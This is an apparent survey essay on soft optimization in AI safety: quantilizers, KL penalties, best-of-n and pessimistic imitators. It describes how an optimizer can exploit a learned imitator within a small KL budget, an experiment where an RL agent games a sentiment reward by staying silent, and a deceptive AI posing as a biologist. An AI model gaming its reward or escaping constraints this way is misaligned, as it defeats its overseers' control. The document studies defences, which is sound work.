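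*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over each response's reward. An adversary can shift this distribution toward lower rewards, but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original. If the rewards are normally distributed and the penalty is τ per nat, the robust score is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. With τ = 1, a response with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 3. A response with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 scores 3.5, so the agent prefers it.

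Designers who know the full distribution of errors don't need to plan for the worst case. In *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp worked out the best actions in several such cases. In one example, true values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the size of the noise varied widely from action to action. A very high score was almost certainly due to noise, so its expected true value was close to zero, the average for all actions. The best actions had scores only a little above zero. The team also simulated an agent whose beliefs about the errors only approximated the correct ones, and the Goodhart effect returned.

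## Choosing a base distribution that can be trusted

A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as b. At the trading firm, b stood for the traders' habits, but to sample from b, a program needs a file of past plans, a model that produces new ones, or a formula that gives every possible plan a probability.

### Records of what people did

When the base distribution is a file of recorded plans, the designers trust the people who acted and very little else. An auditor can read the plans, find out what damage each one did, and calculate the average damage.

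But a file holds only so many plans. If it has 5,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks from five of them, and no value of q gives the agent a plan better than the best one on file. The records also cover only the situations the traders happened to face. A plan that was harmless last March may be ruinous today, because the designers trusted it as a response to the market in March. To get plans for today's market, they need a model of how the traders would respond to it.

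### A model of what people would do

A generative model trained on the records can produce actions for situations that nobody recorded. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that develops a suggestion from Taylor's original paper, calls this a natural way to get a base distribution. It requires the designers to trust the model's guesses about what the people would do, as well as the people themselves.

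A very accurate model may leave the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. Suppose the model predicts with 99% confidence that a trader will choose plan X. Even if every other plan scores higher than X, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise their total probability only from 1% to 10%, so it still chooses X nine times in ten. A less accurate model spreads its probability more widely, but the spread comes from the model's errors, not from the range of plans the trader would have found acceptable.

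The trader could help the quantilizer by choosing at random, though it isn't clear how a person would do that well. People often miss a good plan because they didn't happen to think of it, so a more promising approach is to vary the circumstances slightly and collect the model's predictions. For example, the designers could list the options in another order, make the room a little warmer, or put a random word in the trader's mind. This fails when the changed detail matters to the decision, as the warmth of the room does for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket. Modelling a large group of traders also makes the predictions more varied, but it includes the habits of the worst traders.

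### Asking the model for someone good or capable

Jermyn's version uses a language model trained on human text, with a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. The designers trust the model's portrayal of a good person, but the model may write in the voice of someone who only believes they are good, which fits the prompt just as well.

A single draw from this model is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt can raise the output to the best human level, at some extra risk. For example, the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn sees this as a general danger of giving people more abilities, not one specific to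 AI.

The best of many draws might come from a biologist more able than anyone alive, from an ordinary biologist having the best idea of their life, or from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Suppose the model plays such an AI once in 100,000 draws and the resulting plans always score near the top. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 then picks one of them about once in a hundred decisions. Its expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, but the base distribution's harm now includes harm that none of the trusted people would have done.

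Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since whatever makes the result more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One commenter replies that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that have no generative model behind them, since they are meant to be safer than those systems when the training data are safe and light selection is enough. The commenter worries less about the factor of 1/q than about training data that were never safe. The reply seems right if a task needs only a plan in the top tenth, but Jermyn's objection applies when the task needs something that people almost never produce.

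Another commenter suggests retraining the model on its own outputs, so that the work it produces from an ordinary prompt slowly improves and nobody has to prompt it for anything exceptional. Jermyn doubts that gradual change makes this much safer, because there may be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. After several rounds of retraining, b would also describe behaviour that no person had ever shown.

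### Weighting actions by their impact

The designers could favour mild actions by giving each action a probability that falls as its *impact* rises. Impact could be measured, for instance, by how much the action changes the agent's ability to reach a range of other goals. This would not require a model of people or records of their behaviour.

Trusting b now requires trusting the impact measure, which is another formula that may leave something out. For example, an action can do great harm to one person while barely changing what the agent can achieve. Drastic plans can also dominate b if there are enough of them, even when each has a low weight. Suppose 1,000 plans have no impact and a weight of 1 each, while a billion drastic plans have a weight of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, each. The drastic plans have a combined weight of about 45,000, so a plan drawn from b is drastic 98% of the time.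 Human behaviour doesn't have this problem, because people don't choose evenly among everything they could do.

### Why a close copy can still be unsafe

Most practical proposals use a learned copy of human behaviour as the base distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* whether an agent that stays close to such a copy also stays close to how the people themselves behave.

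Training an imitator keeps KL(trusted policy ‖ copy) small. This divergence is an average over what the imitated people do, so it rises sharply if the copy misses something they often do but barely rises if the copy adds something they never do. A KL penalty then keeps KL(new policy ‖ copy) small. Designers want KL(new policy ‖ trusted policy) to be small, but neither step controls it.

With ordinary distances the two steps would be enough. If two towns are each within five miles of a third, they are within ten miles of each other. KL divergence has no such *triangle inequality*, as Cohen and colleagues show with a choice between two actions. Suppose the trusted people never press a certain button, the copy presses it 1% of the time, and the new policy is identical to the copy. Then:

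- KL(trusted policy ‖ copy) = −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats;
- KL(new policy ‖ copy) = 0;
- KL(new policy ‖ trusted policy) is infinite.

The 1% can be made as small as anyone likes, and the last divergence is still infinite.

Standard imitation methods produce this kind of error. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the divergence from expert to copy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. In its simplest setting, the copy's probability for an action is (times the expert took it + 1) / (visits to that situation + number of possible actions). After 10,000 visits with 100 possible actions, an action the expert never took still has a probability of 1 in 10,100, so an agent that always takes it is only 9.2 nats from the copy. The paper also proves that staying near the copy helps an agent find a good policy from less experience, but that result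 is about learning speed when the reward is correct.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that a designer cannot directly measure the distance from the agent to the human expert, which is the direction that matters, when the expert's probabilities are unknown. Demonstrations allow only the reverse calculation, from expert to agent, and by that measure the button-pressing policy above looks almost perfect.

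A quantilizer that uses the copy as its base distribution can amplify the copy's errors. If the copy presses the button 1% of the time and pressing it scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 presses it 10% of the time. A quantilizer based on the people's actual behavior would never press it, because they never do.

### How an optimizer can exploit an honest imitator

The copy's errors might be scattered and useless to an optimizer. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem gives a reason to expect otherwise.

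Their copy is a *Bayesian imitator*. It assigns weights to a large set of candidate models of the trusted people, raises the weights of those that predict well, and predicts using the weighted average of all the models. In the theorem, the candidates are all the computable models, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's starting weight. This idealized method is called Solomonoff induction.

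For any program that models the traders, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E first happens, such as the exchange opening on a Sunday, and maximizes U from then on. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio. When the exchange does open on a Sunday, the imitator must therefore give at least 2^−Δ of its probability to the maximizing behaviour. The data include no Sunday trading, so they give no reason to rule out any simple hypothesis about what the traders would do then.

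An agent that starts maximizing at that moment diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, or about 0.69Δ nats, over all its remaining actions. Δ is the length of the shortest descriptions of the proxy, the event and a number that fixes the target score, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. For any score below the best achievable one, some policy beats it while staying within this bound. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 693 nats, which is less than a thousandth of a nat per action over a million actions.

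More data barely helps. The number of human actions the imitator has seen affects the limit only because simple events gradually occur, so the simplest one that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The agent doesn't have to look for such an event either, since it can imitate people faithfully and save its whole KL budget until one happens.

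Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be a worse choice than KL even with a perfect copy. An agent maximizing its expected score within a distance of 0.01 would move 1% of its probability from the lowest-scoring actions to the highest-scoring ones, even if people would never take them. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which b gives zero probability.

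The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal scores are bad, which is the case soft optimization is meant for. It also concerns an imitator that nobody can run. It shows that a harmful policy with a small KL divergence from that imitator exists, but not that training would find it. Experiments are needed to test whether real language models are as slow to rule out simple behaviour.

### The teacher that stopped talking

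Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The base model played the student and also served as the base distribution b. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive feeling, and the agent received the score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

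At first the researchers subtracted a fixed KL penalty for each token, but they couldn't find a good setting. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran four agents with the 10-nat budget and three with the 20-nat budget. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to collect much less reward.

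With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5, and many empty exchanges fit into 256 tokens. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model assigned high probability to more, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't reliably produce the pattern, but it used most of its budget trying and succeeded part of the time.

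The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

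A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on a pattern that b produces about once in 22,000 conversations, so it is less strict than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. They are judging the training data here without having measured it.

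They also doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, and they advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer a real language model into simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL divergence from the base model. It doesn't test whether high-scoring behaviour is simple *because* it scores highly. Silence is simple anyway, and it scored well here because of how the classifier treats empty text. A commenter in a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong compared the result to adversarial images, which are changed slightly to make a classifier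 fail. The commenter suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, both token by token and in summary. A summary of the silent lesson would look very odd, though nobody in the discussion had tried the method.

### An imitator that asks for help

The trouble comes from a copy that gives too much probability to things people wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues propose using a copy that errs by giving too little. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

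This *pessimistic imitator* ranks its models of the trusted person by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability any remaining model assigns. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the remaining models differ, and the leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks the person to choose.

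In their example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation is a set of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. After 1,000 steps, the models still under consideration gave one recommendation for the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

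The benefit for KL penalties follows in one line. As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the person's own. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(new policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new policy ‖ trusted policy).

Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. If the person would never press the button, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, and any agent at a finite distance from the imitator must do the same. The same inequality would also restore the quantilizer's guarantee. Sampling from the top q of the pessimistic probabilities makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the person would make it, provided those probabilities add up to at least q.

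The true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. But the guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates, and choosing α requires a guess at w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that no computational model of a person will match the person exactly.

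They also prove that requests for help become rare, by showing that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. Their upper bound on that sum is extremely loose. For the travel agent, with about half a million models of equal starting weight, the bound is roughly 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The low number of requests in the example is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

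An optimizer tied to this imitator sometimes has no acceptable action, so it must be allowed to stop and ask. The larger obstacle is computational, because nobody knows how to approximate the method for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every important hypothesis about the person.

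One commenter on LessWrong objected that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Another commenter replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may limit superhuman performance, and aim for results somewhat better than human and not catastrophic.

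### Copies that are too sure of themselves

In practice, a policy trained to copy an expert can also fail by giving too little probability to reasonable actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained this way. For each situation, the network gave a normal distribution over movements. The variance of that distribution fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where the network had the least data to learn from.

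For normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term

(difference between the means)² / (2 × the reference's variance).

If the agent's average movement differs from the copy's by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. With an overconfident copy, the penalty is therefore largest when the agent departs from the copy's worst guesses. When the researchers reduced a copy's variance while holding its mean fixed, the penalties and training updates grew enormously and learning became unstable. At even smaller variances, the numbers overflowed.

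The usual repairs didn't work on a task in which a robot hand opens a door. Rudner and colleagues compared versions of the base distribution that had the same means and differed only in how they estimated variance. Following the means alone succeeded about 80% of the time. When neural networks estimated the variance, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. All of these versions had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and some averaged over several networks. With a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, success was close to 100%. The Gaussian process takes more computation, and on one task with 15,000 data points it increased the time for each round of training from 12 seconds to 47.

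This is good evidence that a reference should be uncertain where it lacks data, but the purpose was to learn faster from a correct reward. A wide distribution in unfamiliar situations leaves the agent free to explore there, and Cohen and colleagues warn that this freedom is dangerous when the reward is a flawed proxy. Adding uncertainty therefore corrects the copy's overconfidence but gives the agent room to exploit the proxy, unless the agent also hands over control when uncertainty is high.

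### Newer ways to defer

Since 2025, researchers have looked for versions of this idea that a computer can run. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes a method that draws on several models, some of which may be unsafe, and gives no answer when they don't agree enough. A simpler rule in the same paper illustrates why agreement helps. It gives each output the median of the models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' own chances divided by their *overlap*, the total probability on which they all agree. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.5, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unsafe output from each safe model, the limit is 0.4%. The full method can be run efficiently, and its guarantee holds even if no one knows which models are safe.

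Refusing to answer makes a system less useful, and a hostile model may be able to force refusals. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) therefore replaces the refusal with a fallback. If every round of sampling fails, the program chooses among the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, picking the one with the most support under a count designed to limit the influence of bad models. If the safest models overlap by 5%, all 100 rounds fail about 0.6% of the time. The safety proof applies as the number of rounds grows large, so it is less informative about a program that stops early.

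*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the learned reward instead of the base distribution, and its language models did better without a KL penalty than with one.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent maximize most of the time and give up control when something new happens. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a reward of −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar situations, but it can't rule out that a new event will bring −L from then on, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator couldn't rule out a switch to maximizing. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

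They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, while calling on mentors less and less often. They also prove that, with a large enough L, the maximizing part of the agent is never the first to cause any given simple event. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. If the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, and the catastrophe is simple enough to describe, the agent won't cause it either.

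The agent is not computable, and it avoids both harmless and dangerous novelty, including any success its mentors couldn't have achieved. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

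## Choosing the selection rule: top fraction, best of n, or a KL penalty

Designers who trust a base distribution b still need a rule for shifting it toward higher proxy utility. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of b, ranked by proxy utility. Best-of-n draws n samples from b and keeps the one with the highest score. A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from b, and the optimal policy under this penalty has a simple formula.

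### The policy that a KL penalty favours

With a penalty of weight β, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

expected U under π − β × KL(π ‖ b).

The solution is *exponential reweighting*. It multiplies each action's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one:

π*(a) = b(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ b(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives U(a) = β × ln(π*(a)/b(a)) + β × ln Z for every action. If we put this into the agent's objective, the terms in b cancel and leave

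β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the single best policy.

When U is in dollars, β is a price in dollars per nat. The earlier traders choose the cautious plan 90% of the time and the aggressive one 10%. Suppose the aggressive plan earns $2.2 million more. The agent then chooses the aggressive plan 12% of the time at $10 million per nat, 50% at $1 million, and 90% at $500,000. At $100,000, it chooses the cautious plan about once in 400 million decisions.

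As β grows, exp(U/β) approaches 1 for every action and the agent imitates b. As β shrinks toward zero, the agent gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under b. A quantilizer has the same two extremes, but it drops every action below its threshold, while exponential reweighting only makes low-scoring actions rarer.

Exponential reweighting also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every U has the same effect as halving β, so designers who rescale the proxy must reset β. Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking, so rescaling does not affect them.

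### Where the formula came from

Researchers in several fields arrived at this formula before anyone used it to train a language model, and none of them was trying to guard against a wrong goal.

In *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, the base distribution is uniform, so the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for the policy's entropy. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes how Brian Ziebart used this idea in 2010 to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, especially in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Ziebart narrowed the choice by looking for the most random policy that matched the demonstrations on average.

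Watson and colleagues use the formula in reverse. They train a policy to imitate an expert, then treat β × ln(π(a)/b(a)) as the reward for each action, which lets the agent keep improving through practice. If the imitator takes an action five times as often as the base would, that action's reward is about 1.6β. None of this requires the base to be safe. A uniform base, for example, gives a plan that crashes the market as much probability as any other plan.

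The KL penalty also arose in control engineering, where planning over many steps usually means searching for the best action in every state. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) avoids that search by letting the controller set the probability of each possible next state directly, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled probabilities. The best control is then an exponential reweighting of those uncontrolled probabilities, and a change of variables turns the planning problem into linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

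*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that costs 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of about 0.38, including the KL penalty. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5, and ruling out heads entirely costs 0.69, all of it KL penalty. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method computed shortest-path lengths about five times as fast as a conventional method.

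Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, point out that Todorov's controller can reshape all the randomness in a system, including natural randomness outside its control. For example, if wind and rain affect a car climbing a hill, the "optimal" controller changes the weather. They let the controller change only its own part of the system, which makes the equations harder.

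The physicist Bert Kappen worked on a related form of control. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* places his research among efforts to make control problems tractable by turning them into statistical inference problems.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret β differently, as a factor that scales the cost of deliberation. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be eaten, so a realistic theory of choice has to include this cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of the part that remains, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less probable part costs more. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions, so narrowing to a part with probability p costs β × ln(1/p). (Their β is the reciprocal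 of the one used here.) The work needed to compress a gas at constant temperature follows the same law, since each halving of the volume takes the same amount of work.

On this view, an agent stays near b because it lacks time or computing power. A faster computer weakens the penalty on each nat of divergence from b, and an agent with unlimited resources is a maximizer. But designers who want the penalty for safety need β to stay where they set it, however powerful the agent becomes.

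### The penalty as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior belief, exp(U/β) is the weight of the evidence for each action, and π* is the updated belief.

Their example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose a model writes two replies equally often, and the chance of being inoffensive is 90% for one and 30% for the other. With β = 1, the new policy writes the better reply three times as often as the other, which is exactly the ratio that would result from discarding all the offensive cases. With β = 2, the evidence counts for less, and the better reply's share falls from 75% to 63%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also makes the point, in the context of AI alignment, that a strong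 penalty keeps the update modest.

This reading explains why a penalty can help even when the reward is correct. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse* and argue that it comes from the objective itself, since it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

The Bayesian reading also covers quantilizers. The evidence can be a yes-or-no condition, such as a rule that a chatbot must never curse. Updating on that condition restricts b to the texts that meet it and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the condition is that an action scores in the top fraction q, the result is a quantilizer, apart from ties at the threshold.

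However, Bayes' rule is only a way to combine the evidence with the prior, so if the proxy overrates a plan, the error counts as evidence in the plan's favour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### The exact behaviour of best-of-n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n selects each action. Let F(a) be the chance that a single draw from b scores no higher than a. All n draws score no higher than a with probability F(a)ⁿ. If no two actions have the same score, the chance of selecting a is therefore

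F(a)ⁿ − (F(a) − b(a))ⁿ.

Best-of-n is the sampling shortcut described earlier with only one action kept, so it makes no action more than n times as likely. The quantilizer's limit on hidden cost therefore applies with n in place of 1/q.

When every action has a tiny probability, best of n multiplies the probability of an action that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected actions gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. It can be far off for a question like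 "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability.

Ortega and Braun compared the odds that best-of-n and exponential reweighting give to any pair of options. Their algebra implies that best-of-n is an exponential reweighting with ln u as the score and a β of 1/(n−1). Best-of-n has a fixed cap on its probability ratio because ln u cannot exceed zero, however large U gets.

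### Comparing the three rules

| Rule | KL divergence from b | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | ln(1/q) | 1/q |
| Best-of-n | ln n − (n−1)/n | n |
| Exponential reweighting | (expected U under π*)/β − ln Z | exp(highest U/β)/Z, with no fixed cap if U is unbounded |

The entries for quantilizers and best-of-n are upper limits, which the rules reach or nearly reach when every action has a small probability.

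A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and best-of-100 have the same cap of 100, but their divergences are 4.61 and 3.62 nats, respectively. The quantilizer makes every plan in the top 1% 100 times as likely. Best-of-100 comes close to that only for the very best plans, making a plan at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely and one at the 98th about 14 times. In 37% of decisions, best-of-100 picks a plan from outside the top 1%.

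Under the same cap on how much more likely any plan can become, the quantilizer does better than best-of-n. According to Beirami and colleagues' formulas, its choice outscores a random draw from b 99.5% of the time, against 99.0% for best-of-100. With a limit on KL instead, best-of-n does better. Best-of-271 has about the same divergence as this quantilizer and outscores a random draw 99.6% of the time, but it could make one plan 271 times as likely.

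Beirami and colleagues show that designers can estimate the divergence from the number of draws when a quantilizer keeps drawing until a sample clears a fixed threshold. If the program accepts the fourth draw, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 nats. Over many decisions, the average estimate approaches the divergence, ln(1/q), so designers don't have to add up probabilities over every possible text.

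When U is bounded, exponential reweighting limits how much more likely any action can become, but the limit can be too high to help. If scores lie between −1 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(2/β) times as likely as before. This limit is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

The choice of rule can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of a thousand plans, one of which is a trap with a U of 100 and a true value of zero.

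| Rule | KL (nats) | Increase in the trap's probability | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 times | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 95 times | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| Exponential reweighting, β = 20 | 0.4 | 103 times | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| Exponential reweighting, β = 12.8 | 3.6 | 620 times | 64.2 | 2.1 |

At β = 20, the agent is only 0.4 nats from b but already chooses the trap one time in ten. It also gains almost nothing on the ordinary plans, because a β large enough to keep a score of 100 from dominating makes a plan that scores 9 only 1.2 times as likely as one that scores 5. No value of β raises expected V above about 5.2, compared with 5.0 for plain imitation.

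Exponential reweighting does badly in this example because the trap's score is so extreme. But designers who know only the average hidden cost under b can't rule out such a plan, so a cap on the ratio is safer for them. Best-of-n provides that cap, and it is simpler than a quantilizer and has a lower KL divergence, though its expected U is slightly lower.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

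Exponential reweighting achieves the highest expected U of any policy with the same KL divergence from b. A policy with higher expected U at the same KL would also score higher on the penalized objective, which π* maximizes. Plotting expected U against KL as β varies therefore traces the best possible trade-off, known as the *reward–KL frontier*. This trade-off is optimal only for the proxy U. The β = 12.8 policy above lies on the frontier but has the lowest expected V in the table.

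Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, proved an exact formula for the frontier:

gain in expected U = β × [KL(π* ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ π*)].

The proof averages U(a) = β × ln(π*(a)/b(a)) + β × ln Z under π* and under b, then subtracts the second average from the first, which cancels ln Z. With the traders' two plans and β at $1 million per nat, the divergences are 0.51 and 0.37 nats, so the formula gives a gain of about $880,000. A direct calculation gives the same gain, because the agent chooses the aggressive plan 40 percentage points more often and that plan earns $2.2 million more than the other.

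Earlier researchers had observed that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves this as a general law. The relationship still holds exactly when U is normally distributed under b, where the maximum gain is σ × √(2 × KL) and σ is the standard deviation of U. In that case, best-of-100 gains 2.51σ with a KL of 3.62 nats, which is 93% of the maximum for that KL. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 gains 2.67σ with a KL of 4.61 nats, which is 88% of the maximum for that KL. Exponential reweighting reaches the maximum of 2.69σ at 3.62 nats, but it makes a plan that scores 5σ above average about 19,000 times as likely as it is under b.

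Another theorem shows that the gain equals the covariance, under b, between U and exp(U/β)/Z. Developers can therefore estimate the gain, and so the frontier, before any training by sampling responses from the base model and scoring them. Fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, though a small β requires more because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close existing methods come to the estimated frontier on two tasks. A model with about one billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and one with seven billion answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Best-of-n was on or near the frontier at every n they tried, from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms used with a KL penalty, fell well short of it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings.

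The evidence that best-of-n is near-optimal is empirical and comes from only these two tasks. The comparison is least informative at the largest n, because the researchers estimated the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, which would usually miss responses rarer than about one in 10,000. The shortfall of PPO and GRPO still matters to anyone who relies on the theory of KL penalties, because the trained policy may be far from the exponential reweighting in the formula. Best-of-n avoids that problem but must generate n responses to deliver one, while a trained model generates only one.

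## Whether a KL penalty gives the same protection

A quantilizer caps the largest probability ratio, while a KL penalty restrains only the average logarithm of that ratio. This difference can matter a great deal when a rare action is very harmful, although some writers on AI alignment regard a KL penalty as a neater form of quantilization.

### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose the base distribution b causes a disaster once in a million decisions. The disaster has a hidden cost of 1,000,000 and nothing else has any, so b's expected hidden cost is 1. Now take a policy that causes the disaster 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as b does. Its divergence from b is

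0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The KL-penalized policy has an expected hidden cost of 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can be 2.3 nats from b, which is 28 times as far, but it causes the disaster at most once in 100,000 decisions, so its expected hidden cost is at most 10.

The disaster has become 10,000 times more likely, but this adds little to the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of that ratio, 9.2, and weights it by the disaster's 1% probability. A policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, 2.3 nats, could cause the disaster in 20% of decisions.

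Making the disaster rarer under b barely tightens the KL limit on its probability. If b causes it once in a billion decisions instead of once in a million, the quantilizer's maximum probability also falls a thousandfold, but a policy 0.082 nats from b can still cause it about 0.56% of the time. If the rarer disaster is also a thousand times worse, b's expected cost is still 1, but this policy's is about 5.6 million.

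### What would let KL limit the cost

KL can limit hidden cost if very large costs are rare enough. The proof behind exponential reweighting shows that no policy's penalized score exceeds β × ln Z. Putting the hidden cost c in place of U, and 1/λ in place of β, gives

expected c under π ≤ [KL(π ‖ b) + ln(average of exp(λc) under b)] / λ, for any λ > 0.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. If the average of exp(λc), an *exponential moment* of the cost, is finite for some positive λ, then every finite KL budget puts a finite limit on expected cost. The quantilizer's guarantee requires only a finite average cost, which is a much weaker condition.

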